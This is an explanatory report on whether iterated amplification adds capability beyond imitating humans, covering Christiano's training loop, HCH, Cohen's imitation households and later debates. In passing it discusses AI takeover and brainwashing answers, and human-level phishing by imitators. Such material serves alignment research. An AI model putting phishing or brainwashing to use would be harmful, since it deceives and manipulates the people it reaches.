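# Iterated amplification versus imitation: does repeating the loop add real power?

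## What are iterated amplification and imitation of humans?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on tasks that no person can perform, or even judge, without help. A person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of the current AI model. A new model learns to reproduce this team's answers, copies of the new model help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, described the idea in a series of essays and, with two colleagues, in a 2018 paper. They hoped the method would produce an AI that outperforms people and still does what people want.

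Imitation of humans is the simpler alternative to iterated amplification. Engineers train a model once to act as a person would, then run many fast copies of it. In 2021 Chantiel, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in a post titled *Is iterated amplification really more powerful than imitation?* that the two would end up with similar capabilities. The question is hard to settle partly because iterated amplification itself consists largely of imitation.

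### Imitation learning

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In supervised learning, engineers train the model on examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want. They compare the model's output with the wanted one and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After enough examples, the model can usually handle inputs that were not in the training data.

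In imitation learning, a system learns to reproduce the outputs of a demonstrator, usually a human. This is more common than the specialist name suggests. Christiano notes in *How common is imitation?* that object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the photographs, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. Game-playing programs are an exception, because the rules of a game provide a score that the program can try to maximise directly.

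Imitation roughly limits a model to its demonstrator's skill. A model that learned to translate by copying translators may work in a thousandth of the time, but nothing in its training pushes it to translate better than they do. Ajeya Cotra, who summarised Christiano's scheme in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, places imitation at the cautious end of a range of training methods. At the other end, a system learns by trial and error to bring about whatever earns a high rating, and it may find strategies, good or bad, that no person thought of. Keeping a system within the range of known human behaviour lowers the risk of bad strategies but also limits what the system can do. Still, Cotra notes that a model that only matches a person runs much faster than the person, and many copies can run at once. Both iterated amplification and plain imitation draw their power from these advantages.

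### Amplification and distillation

Amplification combines many copies of a model, often with a human to coordinate them, into a slower system that does better than one copy. Christiano, in *Capability amplification* (2019), illustrates it with a question-answering system called A, which can handle only simple questions. Which is more soluble in water, table salt or table sugar? A replies that it does not know. (A present-day chatbot would answer at once; A is weak on purpose.)

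Now suppose a person has twenty seconds and can use A freely. The person asks A how to quantify solubility, and A replies that it is done by measuring how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks about each substance in turn, and A answers that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of table salt and two kilograms of sugar. The person divides one number by the other and reports that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. Christiano writes A⁺ for the person and A together, and A⁺ has answered a question that A could not answer alone.

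A already had both figures, and the person supplied the missing step of fetching and comparing them. The person supplied no chemistry, so A⁺ depends on A for its facts. If A had put the figure for salt at 3,600 grams, A⁺ would have named the wrong substance.

Christiano requires only that A⁺ do better than A. A might take one second to run, while A⁺ may take a whole day and call on A as often as the person likes. This requirement assumes that a human can coordinate several copies of a model so that together they beat a single copy, which Christiano and two co-authors call the key assumption in their 2018 paper. The gain can be small. Ten copies that do ten per cent better than one would be enough, because training can then build on the improvement. The paper cites human organisations as evidence that such gains exist. It adds that copies of a model should be easier to manage than staff, since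 they have no office politics and can work one after another when a task will not split into parallel parts.

Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower, more capable system. It is imitation learning with the slow system as the demonstrator. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates amplification and distillation with long multiplication. Suppose a model can add, but can multiply only single digits or by ten. It can still find 384 × 19 by splitting the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then splitting those until only easy products remain. This takes many calls to the model, each a single run on one input. Distillation then trains the model on the finished answers, with the aim that it will go from "384 × 19" to 7,296 in one call. However, Evans and colleagues warn that a small standard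 neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers this way, even from correct answers.

### The training loop of 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) combine the two steps into one training procedure in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They start from the premise that all training needs a signal, some way to tell good output from bad. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can demonstrate ideal economic policy, and it takes years to see how a policy turned out.

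People can often break a large task into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, uses the example of defending a computer network. A person could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The method needs people who can split tasks this way and can also do the smallest pieces, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

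The paper's notation has four parts:

- H is the human.
- X is the model in training, which starts out giving random answers.
- Amplify^H(X) is the composite system in which H answers a question with the help of several copies of X.
- H′, the human predictor, is a model that imitates only H's part in the composite: asking subquestions and combining the answers.

Training consists of four processes that run at the same time.

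1. The system draws a question Q from a pool of training questions. H writes a first subquestion Q₁ and X supplies an answer A₁. H writes the next subquestion, and so on for a fixed number k of subquestions, after which H gives a final answer A. The system stores the whole transcript: (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H′ trains on the stored transcripts to predict what H did at each point, meaning which subquestion H asked and which final answer H gave.
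3. H′ takes the human's seat. For fresh questions from the pool it writes the subquestions, receives X's answers and combines them, and the system records each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs of question and answer, by ordinary supervised learning, to go from Q straight to A.

H′ reduces the human's workload, because X needs more examples than any person could work through. Splitting a question and combining the replies is easier than answering the question outright, so H′ can learn to do it from far fewer examples. H′ then produces most of X's training data.

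In the experiments, the "human" was a short hand-written program and the tasks were five puzzles, on which X did nearly as well as a model trained on the correct answers. In one puzzle, the task is to find where a given item stands after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated k times, for any k from 2 to 63. H can look up the result of a single shuffle. For an even number of shuffles, H asks where the item stands after half of them, then asks where an item starting there would stand after the other half. For an odd number, H adds one look-up.

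At first X's replies are useless. But H can work out two or three shuffles by look-up alone, so the composite gets those right and X learns to copy its answers. H can then reach any number from four to seven by asking X twice, and X, trained on the results, learns to give those answers directly. Repeating this extends X's range to fifteen shuffles, then thirty-one, then sixty-three. No one ever shows X a correct answer for sixty-three shuffles; the composite works it out by applying the halving rule to what X has already learned.

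Christiano and colleagues describe the dynamic by writing that X "chases this moving target". At each moment the composite does somewhat better than X alone, and training pulls X towards it. Yet X is a component of the composite, so each improvement in X improves the target as well. The moving target has practical consequences for the training run:

- H′ has to keep learning throughout, because the replies it must respond to change as X changes.
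- The composite uses a running average of recent versions of X, which in early experiments made training steadier than using the newest version alone.
- The pool of questions has to contain the subquestions too. X will be no help with sixteen shuffles if its training never included sixteen shuffles.

The loop splits each question only one level deep, and X answers the subquestions directly. The finished X is a single network that answers in one pass, without building a tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may solve problems quite differently from how H split them. They consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

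Amplification and distillation run in parallel, but it is easier to reason about them in separate rounds. Cotra's summary writes the process as one repeated line of pseudocode, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is a human and A is the model being trained. In the first round A is random, so a sensible H ignores it, and the model is simply trained to imitate H. The dispute is about what the later rounds add.

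Expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, has the same structure as iterated amplification. A search through possible moves improves on a network's first guess, and the network learns to copy the result of the search. In Go the rules determine who won, whereas in Amplify^H(X) the only standard for a good answer comes from how the human splits questions and combines replies. In another version of iterated amplification, X learns by trial and error to get the composite's approval. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need this version. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the version in which X copies the composite's answers "imitative amplification", and that is the version to compare with plain imitation.

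### HCH, the ideal behind the loop

Suppose that every round of copying were perfect. After one round, X answers as H would alone. After two, X answers as H would with the help of b assistants who each answer as H would, where b, the branching factor, is the number of subquestions per question. Write N for the number of human-sized pieces of work behind one answer. Each round replaces N by 1 + bN, so after n rounds

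N = 1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹ = (bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1).

With ten subquestions per question, N is 1 after the first round, 11 after the second, 111 after the third and 111,111 after the sixth. Christiano and colleagues hope for a model that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H" in this sense.

Christiano calls the arrangement with no depth limit HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In this recursive definition, a human has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answers the same human would give if they had the machine. The human can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Each person in this tree works on one question for a limited time, perhaps an hour or a day, and carries no memories on to the next.

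Nobody can build HCH. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification reaches it only with infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is useful as a description of the loop's target. Questions about how capable or safe iterated amplification could be then become largely questions about a very large organisation of people with short working days. Unlike HCH, a real system has a tree of finite depth, and every copy in it is imperfect.

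### Four schemes to compare

This report often refers to four ways of using these parts. An example from the 2018 paper's appendix, deciding which of two public transport designs is better for a city, helps to tell them apart. Someone could split this question into the usefulness, cost and risks of each design. They could then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and usefulness into routes, capacity and waiting times, and split each of these further.

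In **plain imitation**, engineers train one model to do what human planners do and set many fast copies to work on the question. The copies organise themselves, so they might divide the problem as above, write a traffic simulator, or argue for the equivalent of three years. Chantiel had this scheme in mind, and it remains a current proposal. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends its safety.

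**One large amplification** uses the same training, but the designers fix how the models are organised. A large group or tree of models that imitate humans works on the question. Each model handles one piece and passes its result up. The whole tree runs again for every new question, and no model learns from the answers.

In single distillation, the designers have a large group of humans or human imitators answer many questions of this kind in advance, then train one model, once, to go from question to answer. The model has to jump from the question to the group's conclusion with no smaller jumps before it.

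In iterated amplification, the model first learns to answer small questions, such as the typical waiting time on a route, then questions that combine a few of those, and eventually questions that compare whole designs. By that stage the people, or H′ in their place, only split questions and combine answers.

| Scheme | What engineers train | Whose answers the model learns from | What runs for each question |
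|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | One human imitator, once | Humans working without the model | Many fast copies of the imitator, free to organise themselves |
| One large amplification | One human imitator, once | Humans working without the model | A large group or tree of imitators |
| Single distillation | One fast model, once (after the imitators, if imitators make up the group) | A large group of humans or imitators | One call to the fast model |
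| Iterated amplification | X, round after round, along with H′ | H or H′ working with copies of the current X | One call to the final X |

A user with more computation available can also amplify the final X once more when a question comes in. Evans and colleagues compare this to the game-playing program AlphaZero, which runs a search on top of its trained network during competitive matches.

The two schemes overlap. Iterated amplification needs some imitation of people, because H′ is itself a human imitator, though a narrow one. Chantiel points out that good enough imitators could read about iterated amplification and carry it out themselves if they judged it the best way to become more capable. They could also look for better algorithms, as human AI researchers mostly do. Chantiel objects to building the loop into the design beforehand, because the imitators might have found something better.

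## Why might imitating humans be enough?

A copy of one competent researcher, running at human speed, offers little more than hiring the researcher would, but copies could be both fast and numerous. A copy running a hundred times faster would do forty years of work in about five months, and a million such copies would do a hundred million person-years of work in a year. Supporters of plain imitation argue that this workforce could do whatever a very large research community could do, including research on better AI, without anyone training a series of ever stronger models. Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that the copies would keep behaving like capable people for that long.

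### Cohen's households

Michael Cohen (2019) made an early version of the case in a LessWrong post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, which asked whether fast copies of ordinary people could police the world well enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The copies wouldn't need to be smarter than people, but there would have to be enough of them, working fast enough, before a less careful team finished something worse.

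Cohen would collect the training data by putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and letting them respond at the keyboard. Keystrokes count as actions, and everything that appears between them counts as an observation. A policy is a rule that turns a history of observations and actions into the next action, and a learning program searches for the policy that best explains the record. Once the fit is good enough, engineers freeze the policy and run many copies. Cohen chose a household partly so that people could take turns and rest. Using a group also addresses a commenter's worry that an imitation of a lone person would soon be in situations the person never faced, such as having nobody to hug.

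The copies' jobs would include writing code, monitoring computers and people, making money and managing other copies. Cohen thought this arrangement had two advantages over HCH. First, intelligent managers could move resources between copies and change who reports to whom, while HCH has a fixed tree. Second, the households would supply examples of ordinary work. If the human in an amplification scheme ends up only managing, Cohen argued, nobody keeps training the system on subtasks such as making a good spreadsheet for the manager to read. The 2018 training loop partly answers this objection, because its pool of questions includes the subquestions. But Cohen is right that the system's abilities depend heavily on which tasks its designers put in the pool.

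A frozen policy will meet situations that no household ever faced, so Cohen's more detailed version keeps humans available to act. The program holds many candidate policies and weights each by the probability, given the record so far, that it is the household's real policy. Before each action, the program estimates how much information it would gain by watching a human choose. If the expected gain is above a threshold ε, a human acts and the program updates its weights. Otherwise the program imitates the household.

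The threshold limits how far the imitation can stray. Write wᵢ for the weight on candidate i, Pᵢ for that candidate's prediction of the next action, and M for the weighted average of all the predictions, which is what the program uses when it acts. The expected information gain is

G = Σ wᵢ · KL(Pᵢ ‖ M).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly M predicts when Pᵢ is the truth. It is zero when the two agree and never negative. If the whole sum is below ε, then each term in it is below ε, including the term for the household's real policy. Dividing by that policy's weight gives

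KL(P_real ‖ M) < ε / w_real.

If ε is 0.001 and the real policy has a weight of 0.1, the divergence is under 0.01, which is a close imitation. If the weight is one in a million, the bound is 1,000, which guarantees nothing. So the result guarantees close imitation only if the real policy is among the candidates and the program already gives it substantial weight. Cohen assumes that the real policy is among the candidates and expects that enough data will raise its weight.

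A commenter pointed out that if the program draws a fresh candidate at every step, the copy could contradict itself, because one draw might assume good weather outside the house and the next bad weather. Cohen proposed drawing one candidate and keeping it until a human next steps in, although the copy's behavior before and after the human's turn could still conflict. Ordinary neural networks are harder to handle because they don't keep a list of weighted candidates, and Cohen saw no obvious way to read their uncertainty off them. Cohen expected a rough estimate of that uncertainty to make the program less efficient, but not less safe. In a separate dispute over whether imitation is safe in general, Cohen and Hutter later answered six published arguments that imitators could cause human extinction.

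### Irrelevant detail and lost memory

The longest objection in the thread is that imitation is wasteful. A system trained to reach a goal can model people as coarsely as the goal allows, which means not at all for chess and only roughly for driving. An imitator has to reproduce whatever shows up in the record, including the typical mistakes of tired people and the occasional decision prompted by an old memory. The commenter pointed out that programs trained by trial and error tend to reach human level in multiplayer games before imitators do. A team that cared less about safety could therefore have a dangerous system working before a careful team had a usable imitator.

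Cohen accepted this for chess and partly for driving, but not for anything as broad as taking over the world. A system with that aim has to predict how people would reason about its moves across many possible plans, while the imitator has to predict only a few people in the situations they are actually in. Cohen also expected an imperfect imitator to make most of its errors in copying people's quirks, since the task determines most of what a person does.

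This last reply is weaker than it looks. Training for prediction rewards a model for each detail it gets right, whether or not the detail matters to the work, so it doesn't steer the model's errors towards harmless details. This is less of a problem for iterated amplification, because X learns only finished answers and H′ imitates only a narrow part of what a person does.

Cohen's scheme also has trouble with memory. Copies that run much faster than people produce far more work than anyone can follow, so a human who steps in can review only the recent past, perhaps the last hundred actions, and any notes the copy has left. Because the program learns to predict what this newcomer would do, even a perfect imitation would behave like a programmer who has amnesia between steps but can reread old work and notes. Cohen agreed with this description, adding that one step could be a large chunk of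 a program rather than a single character.

Earlier, Cohen had listed learning new skills from a textbook among the jobs the copies could do, then withdrew it because of the memory problem. Cohen did not dwell on the withdrawal, but it seriously weakens the wider case. Notes and comments may carry a software project from one copy to the next, even though no copy remembers the earlier work, but a researcher who starts a subject from nothing needs months in which each day's understanding builds on the last.

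Another exchange, about phishing (tricking someone into opening a harmful file or giving up a password), illustrates a limit of human-level imitation. A planner with a good model of the target could test many messages on that model and send the best one. An imitator models a trainer who has only a rough idea of the target, so it phishes about as well as the trainer. Cohen replied that human-level phishing might be enough if a careful team had enough copies of the imitator.

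Nobody in the thread knew how many copies would be enough. Cohen was confident in seven billion, one watcher for each person on Earth, and thought a thousand was plausible. Ten also seemed plausible if they could earn money to pay for more copies, which could earn more in turn. Cohen also roughly estimated that a careful team with f times the computing power of its most reckless rival could have about f copies working at human level on some useful tasks by the time the rival's system became dangerous. The team could have many more if it could then use its training machines to run copies. The critic replied that the rival could use the same strategy. An AI that doesn't need to model people in detail may start earning money sooner, and with less computing power.

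### How an imitator can beat the people it copied

Imitation need not stop at the level of a single demonstrator. Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute worked out why in a simple mathematical model. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, identifies five ways in which a model trained only to predict human answers can give better ones:

- **Noise.** Different people, or one person on different days, answer the same question differently. A model that gives the typical answer avoids much of the scatter.
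- **Specialisation.** People tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the likely answer to a question about fish has mostly learned from people who know about fish. (It also answers questions about astrology the way astrologers do.)
- **Interpolation.** By fitting the answers of several people at once, the model may solve a problem that none of them could.
- **Priors.** A model may start from different assumptions about what patterns are likely. If it trained on old astronomical records, it might pick up a cycle that the astronomers had missed.
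- **Tacit knowledge.** People can often recognise a persuasive text or a pleasing picture more easily than they can make one. A model that has learned their judgements can search for something they would judge highly.

A small example shows interpolation at work. Suppose the answer to any question is a sum of three unknown quantities, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and each question sets a plus or a minus in front of each one. Let the true values be 5, 2 and 1. Person A has seen the answers to two questions:

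- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 8
- w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 4

A subtracts one answer from the other and learns that w₂ is 2 and that w₁ and w₃ add up to 6. A can't tell how the 6 is divided, so A guesses 3 for each. Person B has also seen the first answer, but B's other question was w₁ + w₂ − w₃, which came to 6. B therefore knows that w₃ is 1 and guesses 3.5 each for w₁ and w₂.

Both people are then asked for w₁ − w₂ − w₃, which is 2. A says −2 and B says −1. A model trained on both people's recorded observations can work out that w₂ is 2, w₃ is 1 and therefore w₁ is 5, so it answers 2. It gets the right answer when both humans get it wrong, even though it was trained only to fit human answers.

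This depends on A and B writing down only what they saw. If they wrote down their guesses about every possible question, Cunningham conjectures, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. In the example, those averages are 3.25, 2.75 and 2. The model would then answer the new question with −1.5, and it would answer 2.5 to the question whose answer A knew was 4. If a person instead records only some of what they know, the model will usually do worse than that person on everything left out.

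Cunningham also distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". A model might have a smaller error than the average person, or than the average of everyone's answers. It might beat the best single person, or it might beat whoever is best at each particular question. Averaging out noise and combining specialists can bring a model past the easier standards. To beat the best person on each question, it needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. There was little evidence of this when Cunningham wrote in October 2023. One suggestive case was a system trained to summarise text. Raters preferred its summaries to human ones 70 per cent of the time, but the human summarisers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted.

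The argument from tacit knowledge also goes beyond plain imitation. It relies on searching for the summary that a learned judge will rate highest, which is optimisation, and that search can produce summaries no person would have written. Someone who prefers imitation because it stays close to known human behaviour would have to give up some of that closeness to use this mechanism.

The other mechanisms are compatible with plain imitation and raise its starting level, but they don't supply much growth. If one person records everything, the model in Cunningham's framework ends up with exactly that person's beliefs. By the same reasoning, a second model trained on all of the first model's answers would end up with the first one's beliefs, and repeating this would add nothing. The framework has no amplification step to improve the answers between one model and the next. It is also static, so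 it leaves out the growth that plain imitation can get from imitators doing research.

### Letting the imitators choose the method

Chantiel argued in 2021 that good imitators could choose for themselves between amplification and other ways of improving AI. For example, an imitator's learned parameters might contain a messy procedure for finding a path from one place to another. With ordinary human programming skill, the imitator could write an efficient path-finding program and modify itself to use it, without amplification.

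A commenter granted the point for uploads, which are complete simulations of particular people's minds, because uploads could think of anything the designers of an amplification scheme could. But nobody has uploads, and the knowledge needed to make them might easily lead to a dangerous AI first. Engineers could realistically have only a rough imitation of a person that behaves sensibly in familiar situations for a short time. Elaborate amplification schemes are meant to get something useful and safe out of such imitations. The commenter acknowledged that people dispute whether the schemes can do this.

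Chantiel answered that the imitations need not be anything like uploads. An AI that improves AI might need to know only a few things, such as how to make an algorithm score better on a test without trying to take over the world. Chantiel conceded that iterated amplification could be valuable if imitations were unreliable even in narrow situations.

Chantiel then pointed out that many jobs require a broad understanding of people anyway. A film-maker has to know what audiences consider a happy ending, and how to keep a plot easy to follow without removing the mystery. A system that writes news or teaching material has to know what confuses people. One that plans work for human employees has to know that they dislike boredom, embarrassment and pressure, among many other things. Chantiel doubted that a set of narrow models could cover all this.

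These two claims are in tension. Narrow competence may be enough to start improving algorithms, in which case weak imitators could start early. If useful work needs broad competence, weak imitators won't be enough, and the vague, short-lived copies the commenter described are a real problem for plain imitation. Chantiel's examples count against amplification if combining narrower abilities can't produce a broad understanding of people. But the hope behind iterated amplification is that combining narrower abilities can produce many broad ones, and a list of jobs that need breadth doesn't show that it can't.

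For anyone who still thought amplification necessary, Chantiel suggested doing it only once. Chantiel argued that enough intelligent people or imitations working together, given plenty of time, should solve almost anything that repeated rounds would. The group might not have to be very large, because a few top researchers account for much of scientific progress. A model could learn from the published papers of the best hundred or thousand researchers to produce what they would produce together. Chantiel added that using a single round avoids errors building up from round to round, and suggested a separate fast approximator in case simulating everyone took too much computation.

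Published papers record less of the research process than this plan needs. They report the finished result but omit most of the failed attempts and the gradual change in the researcher's thinking. A model that imitates only papers may learn to write up experiments better than it learns to choose them, and it can't learn the outcome of an experiment nobody has run.

The commenter replied that iteration also provides better training data. If repeated rounds tend to move different starting models towards the same behaviour, a badly chosen first dataset matters less. The commenter admitted that, outside games such as chess, it was unclear what would count as an improvement. Chantiel accepted that iteration could have this benefit but still thought a single step was a viable alternative.

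### Running one person for a thousand years

The question came up again in 2025, in a debate over a plan that used a different kind of amplification. In that plan, a person takes advice from an AI slightly smarter than themselves, under strict rules meant to make bad advice harmless. A model learns to imitate the advised person, then takes the person's place and gets a smarter adviser. One critic asked why anyone would bother with these rounds of advice and imitation. If engineers could make an imitation of an adult called Joe that thinks and learns as he does, they could run a million copies at a hundred times human speed and set them to work on the dangers of AI. That would be much simpler, and apparently no worse.

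The plan's proposer agreed that faithful copies would be a very promising route, but gave reasons to want more. Keeping a copy faithful over a thousand years of thinking may be very hard, and it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be, because no human has lived that long. Copies that work for shorter periods on many problems at once would avoid this, but they would probably fall behind smarter AI systems that ran just as fast. The proposer also wanted, at some point, a method that goes beyond human ability in kind, not only in speed.

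At a hundred times human speed, a thousand years of work takes ten calendar years, so the hardest version of the problem arises only if Joe's copies have to work for a decade without a fresh start. The designers could avoid it by having each copy work for a year or two of its own time, write a report for the next copy and stop. But the million Joes would then be a large organisation of workers with short careers and good notes, and much would depend on how the designers arranged it. This moves plain imitation some way towards one large amplification, where the results depend partly on how the copies are organised.

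In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that a copy of Joe built with current methods would not learn, or not in the way that matters. Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of new information from building new knowledge. Over a twenty-year career, a person's brain changes, and they come to see problems in ways that a fifteen-year-old with excellent notes could not. Byrnes accepts that a language model can imitate "Joe today", and also Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because the training data already contain people who know it. But Byrnes denies that it can imitate the process of learning during that month in a way that would carry over to a new field that people might take years to build.

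Suppose engineers train a network to imitate a game-playing program that improves over a million rounds of practice. The program improves because a learning rule keeps changing its adjustable numbers. The engineers then freeze the network's own numbers and ask it to continue the program's improvement. The network has to reproduce the effect of the program's changing numbers without changing any of its own. An ideal imitator, with unlimited computing power and every possible program to choose from, could find the learning program and run it, but a real network is limited to what networks of its type can do with fixed numbers.

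The 2025 debate included a version of this test in chess. Suppose AlphaZero has trained to grandmaster level, a rating of 2500, and an imitator has seen its whole history of improvement from zero. The question was whether the imitator, once frozen, could continue by itself to 3500, far above any human. The critic was sure it couldn't. The proposer agreed that present methods would fail, but thought a future imitator could succeed if it had a simulator of the game and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have. However, an imitator that plays millions of games and improves from the results is doing its own learning, so this version of the reply concedes much of the critic's point.

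In another thought experiment, Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a textbook on the subject to read while it works. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the book, because each concept depends on earlier ones and the model has to make sense of the whole text anew each time it produces a word.

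A commenter disagreed, arguing that the model can write notes to itself as it goes. One note might explain a matrix in terms the model already handles well, and later steps could start from that explanation. Training could make the model better at writing such notes. Byrnes sees the notes as just more textbook that the model must still understand from scratch at every word. Nobody had run the experiment at the time, and the exchange doesn't settle the question.

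Byrnes's argument gives some support to iteration. If knowledge has to go into the model's weights, a procedure that trains a new model on the results of earlier work can put it there, while a frozen imitator can't. Byrnes did not claim that such a procedure would work, only that the improvement would no longer come from imitation learning.

The commenter also argued, in support of Chantiel, that automating AI research may not require much new understanding of this deep kind. The field already has well-developed ideas about statistics, machine learning and computer engineering, and models learned them in training. There may be plenty of improvements left to find by applying these ideas well, so amnesiac copies could make a lot of progress.

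### AI systems that do AI research

There is some evidence that AI systems trained on human work can be useful for improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, finished research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

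Agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents were better at communication and analysis than at building research infrastructure, and that they still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff had changed which tasks they chose to hand over, which may explain some of the rise over the year.

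None of these agents is a pure imitator. Language models begin by learning to predict human text, which is imitation, but as Cunningham pointed out in 2023, OpenAI then trained its models on people's ratings of their answers. Further training by trial and error can teach a model strategies it never saw a person use, so we can't tell from the figures how far imitation alone would have got. A closer test of Chantiel's claim would be to give the same tasks to a model trained only to predict what people do.

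The figures for whole tasks also leave out the part of research that Chantiel's argument depends on most, coming up with new algorithms. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. According to Infobae, those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people and said that AI had helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers in the same area said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would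 keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

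## Can many rounds reach anything that one large amplification cannot?

As a fallback, Chantiel proposed amplifying once, with a large enough group, instead of repeating the loop. An appendix to Christiano's *Capability amplification* gives this idea more support than Chantiel did. If each new model copies its teacher perfectly, ten rounds of training produce exactly the answers that one large tree of people, ten levels deep, would give.

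### Unrolling the loop

Christiano starts from a model, written ∅, that gives an empty reply to everything. H here includes every tool the person has apart from the model.

Amplifying ∅ gives a system, ∅⁺, that calls only H, because ∅ contributes nothing. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which calls H and ∅⁺. But ∅⁺ consists of calls to H, so we can replace it with those calls, and ∅⁺⁺ also calls only H. By induction, the same substitution works in every later round.

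Suppose a person has time to add only two numbers and may ask two subquestions. The task is to add 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 4 and 7.

- In round one, H adds pairs of numbers unaided, and the model X₁ learns to do the same.
- In round two, H splits four numbers into two pairs, sends them to X₁ and adds the replies. For 3, 8, 5 and 1 the replies are 11 and 6, so H answers 17. X₂ learns to add four numbers directly.
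- In round three, H splits the eight numbers into two fours. X₂ replies 17 and 22, and H answers 39.

We can unroll this by replacing each model with the work it copied. Four people at the bottom add one pair each and get 11, 6, 11 and 11. Two people above them add those results to get 17 and 22, and one person at the top adds these to get 39. These seven people have done what H and X₂ did in round three, without any trained model. The two arrangements would give the same answers to every other question too, including wrong ones. For example, if H always forgot to carry the one, both would make the same mistake.

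The argument still holds if the second subquestion depends on the answer to the first. The tree's shape then varies with the question, but it is still a tree of calls to H. If the loop starts from a language model instead of ∅, that model sits at the bottom of the tree, and one large amplification could use the same model there.

With perfect copying and unlimited computation, n rounds give the same result as one tree of depth n, so in principle iteration can't reach anything that a single large amplification can't. Iteration does change when the work happens, which greatly affects how much computation is needed.

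### The limit of the process

Christiano then lets the number of rounds go to infinity. Under "some simple ergodicity assumptions", the sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which is a policy that amplification leaves unchanged. Ω is very similar to HCH. No computer could run Ω, but it has a short definition in terms of H's behaviour and the rule for combining calls to H.

Christiano doesn't spell out the assumptions. Roughly, the answer to each question has to stop changing as the tree gets deeper, and for some people and questions it won't. If H passes a yes-or-no question to the model and always reports the opposite of the reply, the answers will alternate between yes and no forever. If H passes on every question unaltered and relays the reply, no one in the tree ever works on the question, as a commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) observed, and every policy is a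 fixed point.

Another commenter there, cousin_it, gave a worse example, in which HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition picks out a single policy only if every chain of questions eventually ends, and that designers would have to do some work to rule out the bad solutions. A sensible H does much of this by answering whatever is easy, splitting the rest into smaller questions, and reporting back when stuck.

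If Ω can't do something, no number of rounds with perfect imitation can do it either. Christiano argues that any amplification procedure is also a set of instructions for organising copies of H. So if we can't work out how those copies could collaborate on a task, we can't design a loop that learns the task from them.

### Where the equivalence stops

Real training never copies perfectly, and errors made in one round get into the next round's training data. Better copying also wouldn't remove the limit set by the size of the model X. X has to run on little compute, as a neural network with ten layers might, while the tree can be as large as anyone likes. Some trees will compute things that no ten-layer network can. For those tasks, one large amplification can do more than any number of rounds, unless the user amplifies the final X again.

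Christiano describes a version of HCH built on a prediction algorithm P, in which each answer is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same system. This version can't be more capable than P, since P produces every answer, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable. If P could somehow predict the output of the ideal HCH directly, its predictions would generally be better, but that is harder to implement.

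The learned model may also generalize beyond the sums it was trained on. After training on sums of two and four numbers, X₂ might have learned to add in general, and get eight numbers right before it is trained on sums that long. The composite in round three would then add sixteen numbers correctly instead of eight. A deeper tree would also manage sixteen, so in this case the loop takes fewer rounds but reaches nothing new. The loop would add reach if X learned something that no tree of people could work out.

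Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described knowledge of roughly this kind in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) about debate, a related scheme in which two models argue in front of a human judge. Barnes said that debate works poorly, or at least very inefficiently, for getting at a rule of thumb whose main support is that it worked on all the training data. To check such a rule, a judge would have to go back through the data every time it came up. Neural networks routinely learn rules like this. However, a single distillation could learn them too, so they are a reason to train a model on the tree's answers but not, by themselves, a reason to do it repeatedly. And once X goes beyond what its teacher can do, the teacher's good sense no longer guarantees anything about X's answers.

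### Reachability and obstructions

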